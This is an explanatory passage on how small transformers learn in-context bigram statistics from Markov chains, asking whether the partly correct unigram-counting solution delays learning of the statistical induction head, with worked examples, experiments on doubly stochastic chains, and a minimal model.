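# Does the unigram solution slow the learning of in-context bigrams in transformers?

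## What do the unigram and bigram solutions predict?

In-context learning is the use of patterns in the current input to make predictions, without changing the model's weights. For example, if an invented word appears several times in a prompt with the same ending each time, a language model will usually supply that ending the next time, even though the word never appeared in its training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, often acquire this ability suddenly during training, after a plateau in which the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) barely falls.

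To study such plateaus, researchers train very small transformers on artificial sequences whose statistics they control. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) introduced one of the simplest tasks of this kind. The models first learned the unigram solution, which counts how often each token (each symbol in the sequence) has appeared. After a long time, they switched to the bigram solution, which counts what has followed the current token. Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram solution, which is only partly right, delays the learning of the bigram solution.

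### A new Markov chain for every sequence

The sequences come from Markov chains, in which each token is random and depends only on the one before it. A k × k transition matrix P describes a chain with k possible tokens. The entry P_ij is the probability that token j follows token i, so row i contains the probabilities of every token that could follow i and sums to 1.

Suppose a chain has two tokens, A and B. After an A, the next token is another A with probability 0.9, and after a B, A and B are equally likely. In the long run, this chain spends 5/6 of its time at A and 1/6 at B, because at those shares as many steps lead from A to B as from B to A (5/6 × 0.1 = 1/6 × 0.5). These long-run shares are the chain's stationary distribution, written π.

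Edelman and colleagues draw a new transition matrix for each training sequence. They draw each row independently from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all possible rows equally likely, so a lopsided row such as (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) is as likely as a nearly even one. They then draw the first token from the chain's stationary distribution, π, and run the chain, in most experiments for 100 tokens with an alphabet of two or three symbols. Because the first token already follows π, token counts estimate π from the first position onwards.

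The task requires in-context learning because each sequence has a new transition matrix. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that training on such data cannot reveal the parameters of the next sequence, only what all the sequences have in common. Here, the sequences have in common only that their tokens follow a Markov chain whose rows were drawn from the flat prior. The model has to estimate the transition probabilities from the context.

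Drawing a new chain for every sequence prevents the model from memorising the chains. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, instead drew sequences from a fixed collection of chains, varying its size from 4 to 2,048. With few chains, their transformers predicted well on those chains and badly on new ones. With more than 64 chains, this gap nearly closed early in training, but with 128 chains the error on new ones later began to rise again as the model went back to relying on what it had memorised.

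It remains to measure how good a prediction is. The log loss of a prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Since the next token is random even for someone who has the transition matrix, some of this loss is unavoidable. Edelman and colleagues therefore report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true row p to the prediction q, which is the sum over tokens of p_j ln(p_j / q_j). It equals the expected log loss minus the part that no predictor could avoid, and it is zero only when the prediction matches the true row exactly. For scale, a uniform guess on three tokens has an average KL divergence of ln 3 − 5/6, or about 0.27, when the flat prior generates the rows. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

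### Three guesses about one sequence

Edelman and colleagues illustrate the candidate strategies with this sequence from a three-token chain:

1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2

A predictor that ignores the context gives each token 1/3.

The unigram solution predicts each token with a probability equal to its share of the sequence so far. The fifteen tokens are three 0s, nine 1s and three 2s, so the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They don't depend on which token came last. The optimal prediction from these counts would also use the prior over stationary distributions, but that prior has no simple formula, and the correction is small when the context is long.

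The bigram solution starts from the last token, which is 2. Two earlier 2s have a successor: a 0 came after the first and a 1 after the second. The raw frequencies are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 0. That last zero is a rash forecast on the strength of two observations, and if a 2 did come next the log loss would be infinite. The remedy follows from the flat prior. If c_ij is the number of times that j has followed i in the context, and N_i is the number of observed transitions out of i, the best estimate is

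P_ij ≈ (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k).

The effect is as if every possible transition had already occurred once before the sequence began. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula above by combining a Dirichlet prior with the observed counts, which gives another Dirichlet distribution, and taking the average row under it. Here N_i is 2 and k is 3, so the prediction is 2/5, 2/5, 1/5. After two hundred transitions out of token 2, the added counts would hardly change the prediction.

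The token that the chain in fact produced was 0.

| Guess | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Log loss when 0 follows | KL divergence if the true row were (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Unigram | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.23 |
| Bigram | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The bigram solution does best, and the unigram solution does worse than guessing with no information. One token is a poor test, though. If the next token had been 1, the log loss would have been 0.51 for the unigram solution and 0.92 for the bigram solution. The last column does not depend on which token comes next, but it uses an invented row for token 2 and covers only one row of one chain.

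Averages over a whole chain are more informative. When the context is long, the frequencies estimated from the counts approach their true values, and the expected log losses have simple formulas. The uniform guess has a loss of ln k. The unigram solution has a loss of H(π), the entropy of the stationary distribution (minus the sum of π_j ln π_j). The bigram solution's loss is the average entropy of the rows of the transition matrix, with each row weighted by how often the chain visits its state. The difference between the uniform and unigram losses, ln k − H(π), is the unigram signal of the chain. For the A and B chain above, the three losses are 0.69, 0.45 and 0.39, so the unigram solution achieves almost four fifths of the possible improvement over the uniform guess.

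The unigram signal is exactly zero for a two-token chain that repeats its current token with probability 0.9, whichever token that is, because π is (1/2, 1/2). The bigram solution still lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.33. Chains with a uniform stationary distribution, called doubly stochastic, are therefore the natural test case for whether the signal matters. The signal also tends to shrink as the alphabet grows, because the stationary distribution of a random chain approaches the uniform one.

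### How attention produces the two sets of counts

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in its input. At first, each vector represents only the token at its position. An attention head adds to each vector a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. To set the weights, the head scores each pair of positions and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into proportions. Equal scores give equal weights, but if a few scores are much higher than the rest, those positions get nearly all the weight.

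The unigram solution requires only equal attention scores. In the example, each of the fifteen positions gets weight 1/15, so the unigram prediction is the average of the tokens, (3/15, 9/15, 3/15). One layer with uniform attention can compute this. Attention in an untrained network is already close to uniform, so this solution takes almost no learning.

The bigram solution takes two layers in sequence. Edelman and colleagues prove that one attention head per layer is enough by constructing weights that implement the solution.

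In layer one, the score depends only on distance and is very high for the position one step back, so each position copies the previous token and stores it beside its own token. In the example, position 6 now holds "0, after a 2", and position 8 holds "1, after a 2".

In layer two, the head scores an earlier position highly when the previous token stored there matches the current token. The current token is 2, so only positions 6 and 8 match. Each receives half the weight, and averaging their own tokens gives the raw bigram frequencies (1/2, 1/2, 0).

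Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head. The ordinary induction head, which other researchers had already found in language models, retrieves the token that followed the most recent occurrence of the current token. In this example it would retrieve a 1, while the statistical version averages over every occurrence.

The construction yields raw frequencies, without the added ones. D'Angelo and colleagues found a way to supply them. Many models place a special marker at the beginning of every sequence, and a head can give that marker a fixed score whatever the context contains. Suppose the marker stands for an even mixture of the three tokens and has three times the weight of a matching position. Then positions 6 and 8 receive 1/5 each and the marker receives 3/5, so the prediction is 2/5, 2/5, 1/5, the same as the add-one formula gives. In their experiments, transformers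 trained with such a marker came close to the best possible prediction on chains with five tokens where the next token depends on the last two.

Their analysis also connects the two solutions. Suppose a matching position in layer two has w times the weight of a non-matching one. When w is very large, the head is the bigram counter just described. When w = 1, matches make no difference and the head returns the unigram frequencies, leaving out the first token, which has no predecessor. Values in between blend the two solutions. At w = 10, the head's output for the example is about 0.38, 0.53, 0.09. So if the first layer already copies the previous token, increasing w is enough to move the network from the unigram solution to the bigram solution.

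A one-layer network has no such number to increase. Its score for an earlier position can depend on the token at that position and on the distance to it, but not on the token just before that position, because no earlier layer has copied that information there. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer transformers about eight times as long as their two-layer ones and saw no notable improvement on the unigram loss.

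### In what sense the unigram solution is simpler

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that reduce the loss) to learn simple predictors before complex ones. The idea draws on two early papers. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) showed that networks with randomly chosen weights mostly compute functions with short descriptions. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's early gains in training. Only the 2019 result concerns the order of learning, which is the sense of simplicity bias used here.

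Nakkiran and colleagues proposed no general measure of complexity, and they expected the right one to depend on the training algorithm, the starting weights and the architecture. This risks a circular argument, in which a solution is called simple because the network learned it first, and its simplicity is then used to explain why the network learned it first. The Markov chain task mostly avoids this problem because unigram counting is also simpler by other measures. It takes one layer, while bigram counting takes two. For three tokens, it involves two free parameters per sequence, compared with six for a full transition matrix. It also ignores token order, so Park and colleagues shuffle the context to find out which method a model is using. Shuffling preserves the unigram frequencies but destroys the bigram ones.

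The count of free numbers is relevant to a recent theory that treats learning as data compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) argues that a network moves to a more complex predictor only when this shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the predictor. This makes the preference for unigrams unsurprising, but it doesn't predict a plateau, because the theory is about the amount of training data rather than progress within a single training run.

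It is therefore easy to accept that a network finds the unigram solution first, but much less clear whether this helps or delays learning the bigram solution. Edelman and colleagues call these possibilities a "stepping stone" and a "stumbling block". The unigram solution could help because it already averages tokens from the context and turns the average into a forecast, and the bigram solution needs both. In theoretical work on other tasks, simple partial solutions also speed up learning. The unigram solution could cause delay because it doesn't use the copying layer, so a network can get good at unigram counting without learning to look one token back. On chains like the A and B example, the network also achieves most of the available gain before the second layer has anything to match. Edelman and colleagues cautiously favoured the stumbling block, because their networks learned the bigram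 solution sooner from doubly stochastic chains alone than from the same chains with extra sequences added in which unigram counts were all there was to learn.

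## How do we know that training stalls at the unigram solution?

A flat stretch in a loss curve shows only that a network has nearly stopped improving. To find out what the network was doing during that stretch, Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions throughout training with those of each candidate solution, and also looked at its attention weights.

### The base run

Edelman and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. It had no MLPs (the small feed-forward networks that usually follow each attention layer), because the task does not need them. The vector at each position held only 16 numbers. The network encoded position as relative distance, so an attention score could depend on how far back a token was.

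They trained it with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.00003. Each batch had 64 sequences of 100 tokens. A run covered about 125,000 sequences, or roughly 2,000 updates, and took less than ten minutes on one inexpensive graphics card. During training the network predicted every next token in a sequence, but the measurements use only the last position, where the context is longest.

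The loss fell quickly at first, then barely improved for a long time, then fell quickly again to near the best possible value. In the run with three tokens, the second drop came after about 92,000 sequences, so the plateau took up most of the training.

The first piece of evidence is the height of the plateau, which matched the loss of the unigram solution on both two-token and three-token chains. For two-token chains from the flat prior, the uniform guess has an average KL divergence of about 0.21 from the true row, with rows weighted by how often the chain visits them. With a long context, the unigram solution reduces this to about 0.08 and the bigram solution reduces it to nearly zero. The network therefore made about three fifths of the possible gain almost at once, and the rest came only after a long delay.

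### Comparing predictions

A network's loss could match the unigram solution's by coincidence. For example, a network that mixed a half-learned bigram solution with a uniform guess might have the same loss without counting unigrams. Edelman and colleagues therefore computed the predictions of the uniform, unigram and bigram solutions on the same test sequences, and measured the KL divergence from each of these to the network's own predictions. The comparison doesn't use the true transition matrix, so a value near zero means that the network gives nearly the same probabilities as that solution, whether or not they are accurate.

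In the fifteen-token example from the previous section, the unigram prediction was (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the bigram prediction was (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If a network's output were (0.22, 0.56, 0.22), its distance would be 0.003 from the unigram solution, 0.09 from the bigram solution and 0.10 from the uniform guess, so it would clearly be counting unigrams. An output halfway between the uniform and bigram predictions would be 0.12 away from the unigram solution. The measure can therefore distinguish two networks that have the same loss.

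Edelman and colleagues found that the network's distance to the uniform guess was zero at the start of training. When the loss first dropped, the distance to the unigram solution fell almost to zero and stayed there throughout the plateau. The distance to the bigram solution also fell early on but remained clearly larger. When the loss dropped a second time, the distance to the unigram solution rose and the distance to the bigram solution fell. The network was thus closest first to the uniform guess, then to the unigram solution, then to the bigram solution, and each switch coincided with a drop in the loss.

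This is good evidence that the network was counting unigrams on the plateau. Bigrams may still have contributed a little, since the distance was near zero but not exactly zero, and the loss improved slightly during that time.

### What the attention weights show

The attention weights changed along with the predictions. Early in training, after about 3,000 sequences, both layers spread their attention evenly over the context, which is enough to count unigrams. By the end, the two layers had formed a statistical induction head.

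Late in the plateau, after about 92,000 sequences, layer one's attention weights had become uneven. Uniform attention over a sequence of 100 tokens gives each position a weight of about 0.01, and layer one still gave no distance more than a few hundredths of its attention on average. By the end, the position one step back had nearly all the weight. So the circuit had begun to form before it had much effect on the loss.

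The layer-two weights are harder to interpret. Layer two operates on layer one's output, as Edelman and colleagues pointed out in the first version of their paper, so its attention pattern can look very different from the final one even when its own weights are nearly final.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give more direct evidence of the mechanism in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained a larger two-layer transformer, with MLPs, on chains with ten tokens. To find which internal connections mattered, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed. In the unigram phase, layer one pooled the context almost evenly, and the MLP after it turned the resulting token frequencies into a prediction. The current token had essentially no influence. This is what we would expect from unigram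 counting, and intervening on the network gives better evidence for it than attention weights alone.

Gibson and colleagues drew their sequences from a fixed collection of chains, as Park and colleagues did, so their network could also memorise the chains. For almost every collection size, the network's early output was closest to the unigram solution. It then switched abruptly to the bigram solution if the collection was large enough, or memorised the chains if there were few.

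### Seeds, depth and the number of tokens

The result of one training run could be a fluke of its random starting weights or training sequences. Edelman and colleagues varied both by repeating the three-token experiment with ten random seeds. The length of the plateau varied a little, but every run went through the same two drops with a plateau between them.

Adding MLPs made the curves noisier but left the stages in place. Removing a layer had a much larger effect. The one-layer transformers never got past the unigram loss, even after about a million sequences, with or without MLPs and with either relative or absolute position information. This agrees with the theoretical result in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the bigram task unless it is exponentially large. The two-layer network on its plateau was therefore predicting about as well as a network that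 could not realistically do better.

With an alphabet of eight tokens, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen the sequences from 100 tokens to 200 before the unigram phase became visible. Part of the reason is that the unigram signal shrinks as the alphabet grows. For larger alphabets of k tokens, it is roughly (k − 1)/(2k(k + 1)), which is about 0.05 for eight tokens. A uniform guess on eight tokens has an average KL divergence of about 0.36, so knowing the stationary distribution perfectly would reduce the divergence by only about a seventh.

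The network also has to estimate those shares from the context, which adds an error of about (k − 1)/(2T) for k shares and T tokens. With k = 8, the error is about 0.035 at T = 100 and half that at T = 200. In the shorter sequences, raw counts would therefore lose most of their small advantage over the uniform guess, and a network in its unigram phase would look much like one that had learned nothing. Gibson and colleagues had a similar problem with ten tokens, where the unigram predictions were so close to uniform that their network resembled several candidate solutions at once.

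With eight tokens and the shorter sequences, a plateau still came before the final drop, although no separate unigram phase was visible. This matters for the cause of the delay because a long plateau can evidently occur even when unigram counting helps the network very little.

Whether training stalls at the unigram solution depends on the details of the architecture as well as on the task. Edelman and colleagues also trained a minimal model that can represent both solutions but reduces the transformer's two layers to a small matrix and a list of positional weights. In the first version of their paper, this model spent little or no time at the unigram solution. In the later version, which normalised the positional weights with a softmax, it went through two stages, as the transformer did.

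### Chains with a longer memory

If networks learn simple counts before complex ones, they should also do so when the next token depends on more than one earlier token. In a trigram chain, it depends on the last two, so with a vocabulary of three tokens, the transition table has nine rows, one for each pair, instead of three. The bigram solution is then also only partly correct, because it predicts better than counting unigrams but worse than counting what followed the last pair.

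Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads per layer on trigram chains, with a context of 200 tokens. The network's predictions were closest first to the uniform guess, then to the unigram, bigram and finally trigram solutions, with plateaus and sudden drops along the way. Models with a single head per layer did not get past the bigram solution. The extra heads let the first layer copy the previous token with one head and the token before that with another. Edelman and colleagues acknowledged, however, that follow-up work by other researchers found that one head per layer can be enough with sufficiently long training.

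In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) reproduced the staged learning with their own code. They trained a transformer on 4-gram chains, in which the next token depends on the last three. In their plot, the plateaus in the test loss line up with the losses of the unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram solutions.

They examined the trigram case in more detail, with a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of 32 tokens. Their transformer had two heads in layer one and a single head in layer two. At first, both heads in layer one attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one of them was redundant. One head then switched to the token two steps back, and the loss fell to the trigram level. The same stages appeared in a more standard attention-only transformer, although there one head sometimes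 had not yet formed during the bigram plateau.

With randomly drawn trigram chains, the token two steps back is, on average, as informative as the token one step back. A network could therefore match on the token two steps back alone and predict about as well as the bigram solution does. Varre and colleagues repeated the run with several seeds, and the heads never attended to the token two steps back before they had attended to the token one step back. They conjecture that matching the current token is easier to learn because layer two receives that token directly, without needing layer one to copy it. If so, when a network finds a partial solution depends on how easily it can build that solution from the available parts, as well as on how well the solution predicts.

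When Varre and colleagues added MLPs to their trigram model, the only intermediate plateau left was at the unigram loss. After it, a single head learned to attend to both of the last two tokens, and the network skipped the bigram stage. Across these experiments, the unigram stage was more persistent than the bigram stage.

Varre and colleagues also found that the gradient stayed small on the plateaus during training and spiked during the jumps between them. Their theory shows that the gradient nearly vanishes at such partial solutions, which is one possible explanation for the slow progress.

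### Passing through a solution and being delayed by it

There is strong evidence that networks stall at the unigram solution before learning the bigram one. Several groups have observed this with different optimisers, alphabet sizes and architectures, and the networks' predictions, losses and internal circuits all support it.

Showing that training stalls at the unigram solution doesn't show that the unigram solution makes the wait longer. A network might always need about 90,000 sequences to build a working two-layer circuit, whatever else it is learning. It would still learn unigram counting in the meantime, because that is quick to learn and lowers the loss. The loss curve, the distances to the three solutions and the attention patterns would look just as they do now, though the unigram solution would have delayed nothing. The curves could look like this even if learning unigrams had shortened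 the wait.

A network can keep changing while its loss is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the attention patterns of transformers trained on mathematical and algorithmic tasks improved gradually before the loss suddenly fell. If the same is true of Markov chains, then during part of the plateau the induction head is forming but does not yet work well enough to lower the loss much. The uneven weights that Edelman and colleagues saw late in their plateau fit this reading. Finding out how much of the remaining time is due to the unigram solution requires a comparison with training on data in which counting unigrams is useless.

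## Does learning speed up when the unigram signal is removed?

If the unigram solution delays the bigram one, a network should learn to count bigrams sooner from sequences in which unigram counts are useless. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the chains that generate the training sequences. They kept the same kind of two-layer transformer and always measured the loss on the original distribution, whose chains have rows drawn from the flat prior. To do well, a network has to count bigrams in general rather than use a method that works only on its training chains.

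### The two extreme families

In a doubly stochastic chain, the columns of the transition matrix sum to 1 as well as the rows, which makes the stationary distribution uniform. If a chain with k tokens spends 1/k of its time at each token, then one step later the share of token j is the sum over i of (1/k) × P_ij, or 1/k times the sum of column j. Column j sums to 1, so the share is still 1/k. In a long sequence, every token therefore appears about equally often, whatever the individual transition probabilities are, and a network that counts unigrams ends up guessing uniformly.

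In a unigram-optimal chain, all rows of the transition matrix are identical, so the next token does not depend on the current one. The shared row is also the stationary distribution, so unigram and bigram counts estimate the same probabilities, but bigram counts use fewer observations. In a sequence of 100 tokens from a three-token alphabet, only about 33 transitions start from any one token. Estimating three probabilities from counts gives an average KL divergence of about 0.03 with 33 observations and 0.01 with 100. The unigram solution is therefore slightly more accurate than the bigram solution on these chains, as well as simpler.

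Three chains with two tokens, A and B, show how the unigram signal varies. The table gives each solution's expected log loss when the context is long.

| Chain | Row after A | Row after B | Stationary distribution | Uniform | Unigram | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (6/7, 1/7) | 0.693 | 0.410 | 0.375 |
| Doubly stochastic | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
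| Unigram-optimal | (6/7, 1/7) | (6/7, 1/7) | (6/7, 1/7) | 0.693 | 0.410 | 0.410 |

According to the formulas in the first section, the unigram solution on the ordinary chain achieves 0.283 of the possible 0.318 improvement in loss over the uniform guess, or about 89%. A network that has learned it can reduce its loss by only another 0.035 by learning bigrams.

The doubly stochastic chain from the first section repeats its current token with probability 0.9. It differs from the ordinary chain only in what follows a B, but on this chain the unigram solution gains nothing and the bigram solution gains 0.368.

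### A graded series between the extremes

In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a series of distributions that ran from one extreme to the other, using two tokens for simplicity. A number p between 0 and 1 sets how the two rows of each matrix relate. They constructed each matrix as follows.

1. Draw x uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the probability that A comes next after one of the two tokens.
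2. Compute μ = x + p(1 − 2x).
3. Draw y uniformly between μ − 0.2 and μ + 0.2, and cut it off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. This is the probability that A comes next after the other token.
4. Toss a coin to decide which token gets x and which gets y.

When p = 0, μ equals x, so the two rows are nearly the same and the chain is close to unigram-optimal. When p = 1, μ equals 1 − x, so the chain is close to doubly stochastic. (The colour scale in the paper's plot runs the other way, with 0 for uninformative unigrams.) If x is 0.8 and y falls exactly on μ, the gains at three values of p are these:

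| p | The two rows | Gain from unigrams over a uniform guess | Further gain from bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.193 |

Neither end of the series is pure, because step 3 adds a random offset. At p = 1, for example, y might be 0.3 instead of 0.2. The chain would then spend 60% of its time at A, and the unigram solution would gain 0.02 over a uniform guess.

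The transformers learned faster when the training chains had little unigram signal, and their loss curves had no long plateau. Edelman and colleagues concluded that a network skips the unigram solution when that solution does not help predict the next token.

This result fits the idea that the unigram solution causes the delay, but lowering p both strengthens the unigram signal and shrinks the further gain from bigrams. Near the unigram-optimal end, the bigram solution adds almost nothing, so a network would learn it slowly there even if unigram counting did no harm. A better test would add unigram signal to the training data without reducing the bigram signal.

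### Adding unigram-optimal sequences to doubly stochastic ones

Edelman and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the NeurIPS version of the paper. They trained one group of transformers only on sequences from doubly stochastic chains, and a second group on a random mixture of sequences, 75% from doubly stochastic chains and 25% from unigram-optimal ones. Within each family, every possible matrix was equally likely.

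For three tokens, the average losses over these training sequences (again with a long context) work out as follows:

| Training sequences | Uniform | Unigram | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly stochastic only | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.883 |
| Unigram-optimal only | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 75% doubly stochastic, 25% unigram-optimal | 1.099 | 1.032 | 0.871 |

Unigram counting does not lower the loss for the network that trains only on doubly stochastic chains. On the mixture, it lowers the average loss by 0.066, and all of that gain comes from a quarter of the sequences. The bigram solution lowers the loss on the mixture by 0.228, so unigram counting achieves a little less than a third of the possible gain. The incentive to learn it is therefore weaker than in the original two-token distribution, where it achieves about three fifths of the gain.

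How the two groups' loss curves compare depends on what the horizontal axis counts. Edelman and colleagues counted only doubly stochastic sequences, so at every point on the axis the mixture group has had a third more data and a third more updates. At 60,000, for example, networks in both groups have trained on 60,000 doubly stochastic sequences, but those in the mixture group have also trained on about 20,000 unigram-optimal ones. With 64 sequences per update, this is about 940 updates for the doubly stochastic group and 1,250 for the mixture group.

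Despite this advantage, the mixture group took longer to converge. The chosen axis understates this gap, because counting all the sequences would have stretched the mixture curve to the right by another third.

If the unigram-optimal sequences had no effect on learning, they should have made little difference on this axis. Each batch in the mixture group contained about 48 doubly stochastic sequences instead of 64, but there were more batches, so the total amount of useful data was the same. The extra sequences evidently interfered with learning. Unigram counting is the most likely cause, since it is the only thing the extra sequences reward, but they also differ from the doubly stochastic ones in other ways that could matter.

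In the graded series, a run at the unigram-optimal end may have been slow because it lacked material for learning bigrams. The mixture group learned more slowly than a group with the same amount of this material.

The experiment measures how much adding unigram-optimal sequences to doubly stochastic ones slows learning. Neither group trained on the original distribution, where the unigram and bigram signals come from the same sequences. There, a typical chain drawn from the flat prior has both uneven token frequencies and rows that differ from each other. In the mixture, each sequence has only one kind of signal. It is reasonable to expect the unigram solution to interfere in both cases, but the experiment does not show how much of the plateau in an ordinary run is due to that interference.

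### How strong is the result?

Edelman and colleagues specify 3 × 3 matrices in their paper's appendix but describe the same comparison with 4 × 4 matrices in their blog post about the paper, and they don't explain the difference. They may have run the experiment at both sizes, in which case the effect does not depend on having exactly three tokens, or one of the descriptions may be a mistake. The size matters little for the logic of the test, since unigram counting would lower the average loss on the mixture by 0.076 with four tokens and by 0.066 with three.

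At one point, the appendix also calls the doubly stochastic group's curve a training loss. If it were one, the comparison would be unfair, because the two groups train on different data. However, the plot's title, its caption and the rest of the appendix indicate that both curves show the loss on the original distribution.

The blog post has the better statistics. Edelman and colleagues trained each group with ten random seeds, which varied both the starting weights and the sampled data, and plotted the mean loss with 95% confidence intervals. For each seed, they used the same doubly stochastic sequences in both groups, so neither group could learn faster just because it happened to draw more informative sequences.

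The mean loss over ten seeds declines more gradually than the loss of any single network, because each network's loss falls suddenly but at a slightly different time.

The main gap in the evidence is the size of the effect. Edelman and colleagues describe learning without the unigram signal as "much faster", but neither the paper nor the blog post gives a ratio or the number of sequences saved. Their ordinary three-token run needed about 92,000 sequences before the loss began its second drop. Without a figure for the doubly stochastic runs, we can't tell whether the unigram solution accounts for most of that delay or a small part.

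### One drop instead of two

Edelman and colleagues found that the loss of the doubly stochastic group fell once, without the plateau at the unigram loss that separates the two drops in ordinary training. This is expected if the unigram solution is no better than a uniform guess. With no easy early improvement available, the loss stays near the uniform level until the statistical induction head begins to work.

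Removing the unigram signal therefore shortens the delay before the network learns in-context bigrams but does not eliminate it, because the two-layer circuit still takes time to form. The plateau in the eight-token runs described earlier also suggests this.

The previous section raised the possibility that a network always needs about the same time to build the two-layer circuit, whatever else it learns. The mixture experiment is evidence against this, because the extra unigram-optimal sequences delayed the drop. Building the circuit does seem to account for some of the wait, but the training data can apparently lengthen it.

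### Do the faster networks learn the same solution?

A network that learns quickly from special training chains might learn something that works only on them. This is a real risk with two tokens, because a doubly stochastic matrix then has rows (a, 1 − a) and (1 − a, a), so the current token is equally likely to repeat whether it is A or B. A network could predict well by counting how often any token repeats, without keeping separate counts for A and B.

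This shortcut would fail on the ordinary chain in the first table, where about 83% of transitions are repeats, almost all of them A followed by A. After a B, a network that counted repeats would predict another B with probability 0.83, but the true probability is 0.4.

In the graded series, the random offset weakened the link between the two rows, so the shortcut would have been less accurate even in training. With three tokens, the column sums still link the rows, but more loosely. A three-token doubly stochastic matrix has four free parameters, compared with six for an arbitrary transition matrix.

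Edelman and colleagues report that the transformer trained only on doubly stochastic chains predicted well on the full original distribution, and its final attention weights formed an induction head. The networks therefore did not learn a shortcut of this kind. If the faster networks had learned an easier task, their speed would not be evidence about the plateau.

Networks trained on one family of chains do not always transfer well to another, though. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on chains with 30 tokens and sequences of 1,000 tokens. They drew the rows from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, rather than the flat prior's 1, so rows tended to have only a few likely successors. When they tested the networks on chains with more even rows, the error rose considerably.

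The add-one formula from the first section suggests why. With parameter α, the best estimate adds α to each count instead of 1, which adds kα imaginary transitions to each row. With 30 tokens, this is 3 imaginary transitions when α is 0.1 and 30 when α is 1. A 1,000-token sequence has on average about 33 real transitions out of each token, so a network that has learned to add 3 imaginary transitions would be much too confident on chains where it should add 30.

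With three tokens and sequences of 100, there are also about 33 real transitions per token, but the flat prior adds only 3 imaginary ones. The prior therefore has much less influence there, which may partly explain why the networks of Edelman and colleagues transferred so well from doubly stochastic chains to the original distribution.

### The mixture group ends slightly ahead

After both groups converged, the mixture group had a slightly lower loss on the original distribution. Edelman and colleagues mention this without explaining it. One plausible reason is that the mixture covers more of the variety in the test chains. Nearly all chains from the flat prior have uneven long-run token frequencies, and a training set of only doubly stochastic chains contains none of these.

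So the extra sequences slowed learning but slightly improved the final loss. "Faster" here refers to when the loss drops. The doubly stochastic group might not be faster by another measure, such as the time needed to reach the mixture group's final loss, because it levelled off slightly above that loss.

### Variants of the experiment

Later work on the same task has mostly varied other properties of the training data. Lepage and colleagues varied the number of different chains, from 1 to 10,000, and the length of the vector at each position, from 8 to 512 numbers. Large networks memorised the chains when there were few of them. Networks with vectors of up to 32 numbers neither memorised the chains nor learned the bigram solution. With enough chains, large enough networks switched abruptly from memorising to estimating the transition probabilities from the context, and the attention pattern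 of an induction head appeared.

They also trained networks on a single chain, randomly renaming its tokens for each sequence, and this worked about as well as drawing a new chain every time. Renaming the tokens does not change the entropy of the stationary distribution, so all the renamed chains had the same unigram signal. The experiment therefore cannot show whether that signal affects the speed of learning. But as in the doubly stochastic runs, a narrow family of training chains was enough for a network to learn the bigram solution and apply it to chains it had not trained on.

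*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* reports that the shape of the overall token (unigram) distribution appeared to influence whether induction heads formed, but only in borderline cases.

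## What does the unigram signal do to the gradients of the two layers?

Removing the unigram signal speeds up training, but the experiments do not show how. To find a mechanism, Edelman and colleagues calculated gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight and so set the direction and size of every training update. A transformer has too many interacting weights to calculate these exactly, so they used the minimal model mentioned earlier, which has one set of weights for each layer of the statistical induction head.

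### The minimal model

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, the model is

f(E) = mask(E W (softmax(M) E)^T) E.

E is the sequence written as a table, with one row per position and a 1 in the column of that position's token. The model learns a k × k matrix W and a list v with one number for each distance back in the sequence. M arranges the numbers in v so that the weight between two positions depends only on how far apart they are. The mask hides later positions from earlier ones.

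1. For each position, the model mixes the tokens at that position and before it. The softmax of v sets the share of each distance in the mixture. This stands in for layer one.
2. The model gives the position a score by looking up W in the row of the current token and the columns of the tokens in the mixture. This stands in for layer two.
3. It adds each position's score to the total for the token at that position. A final softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

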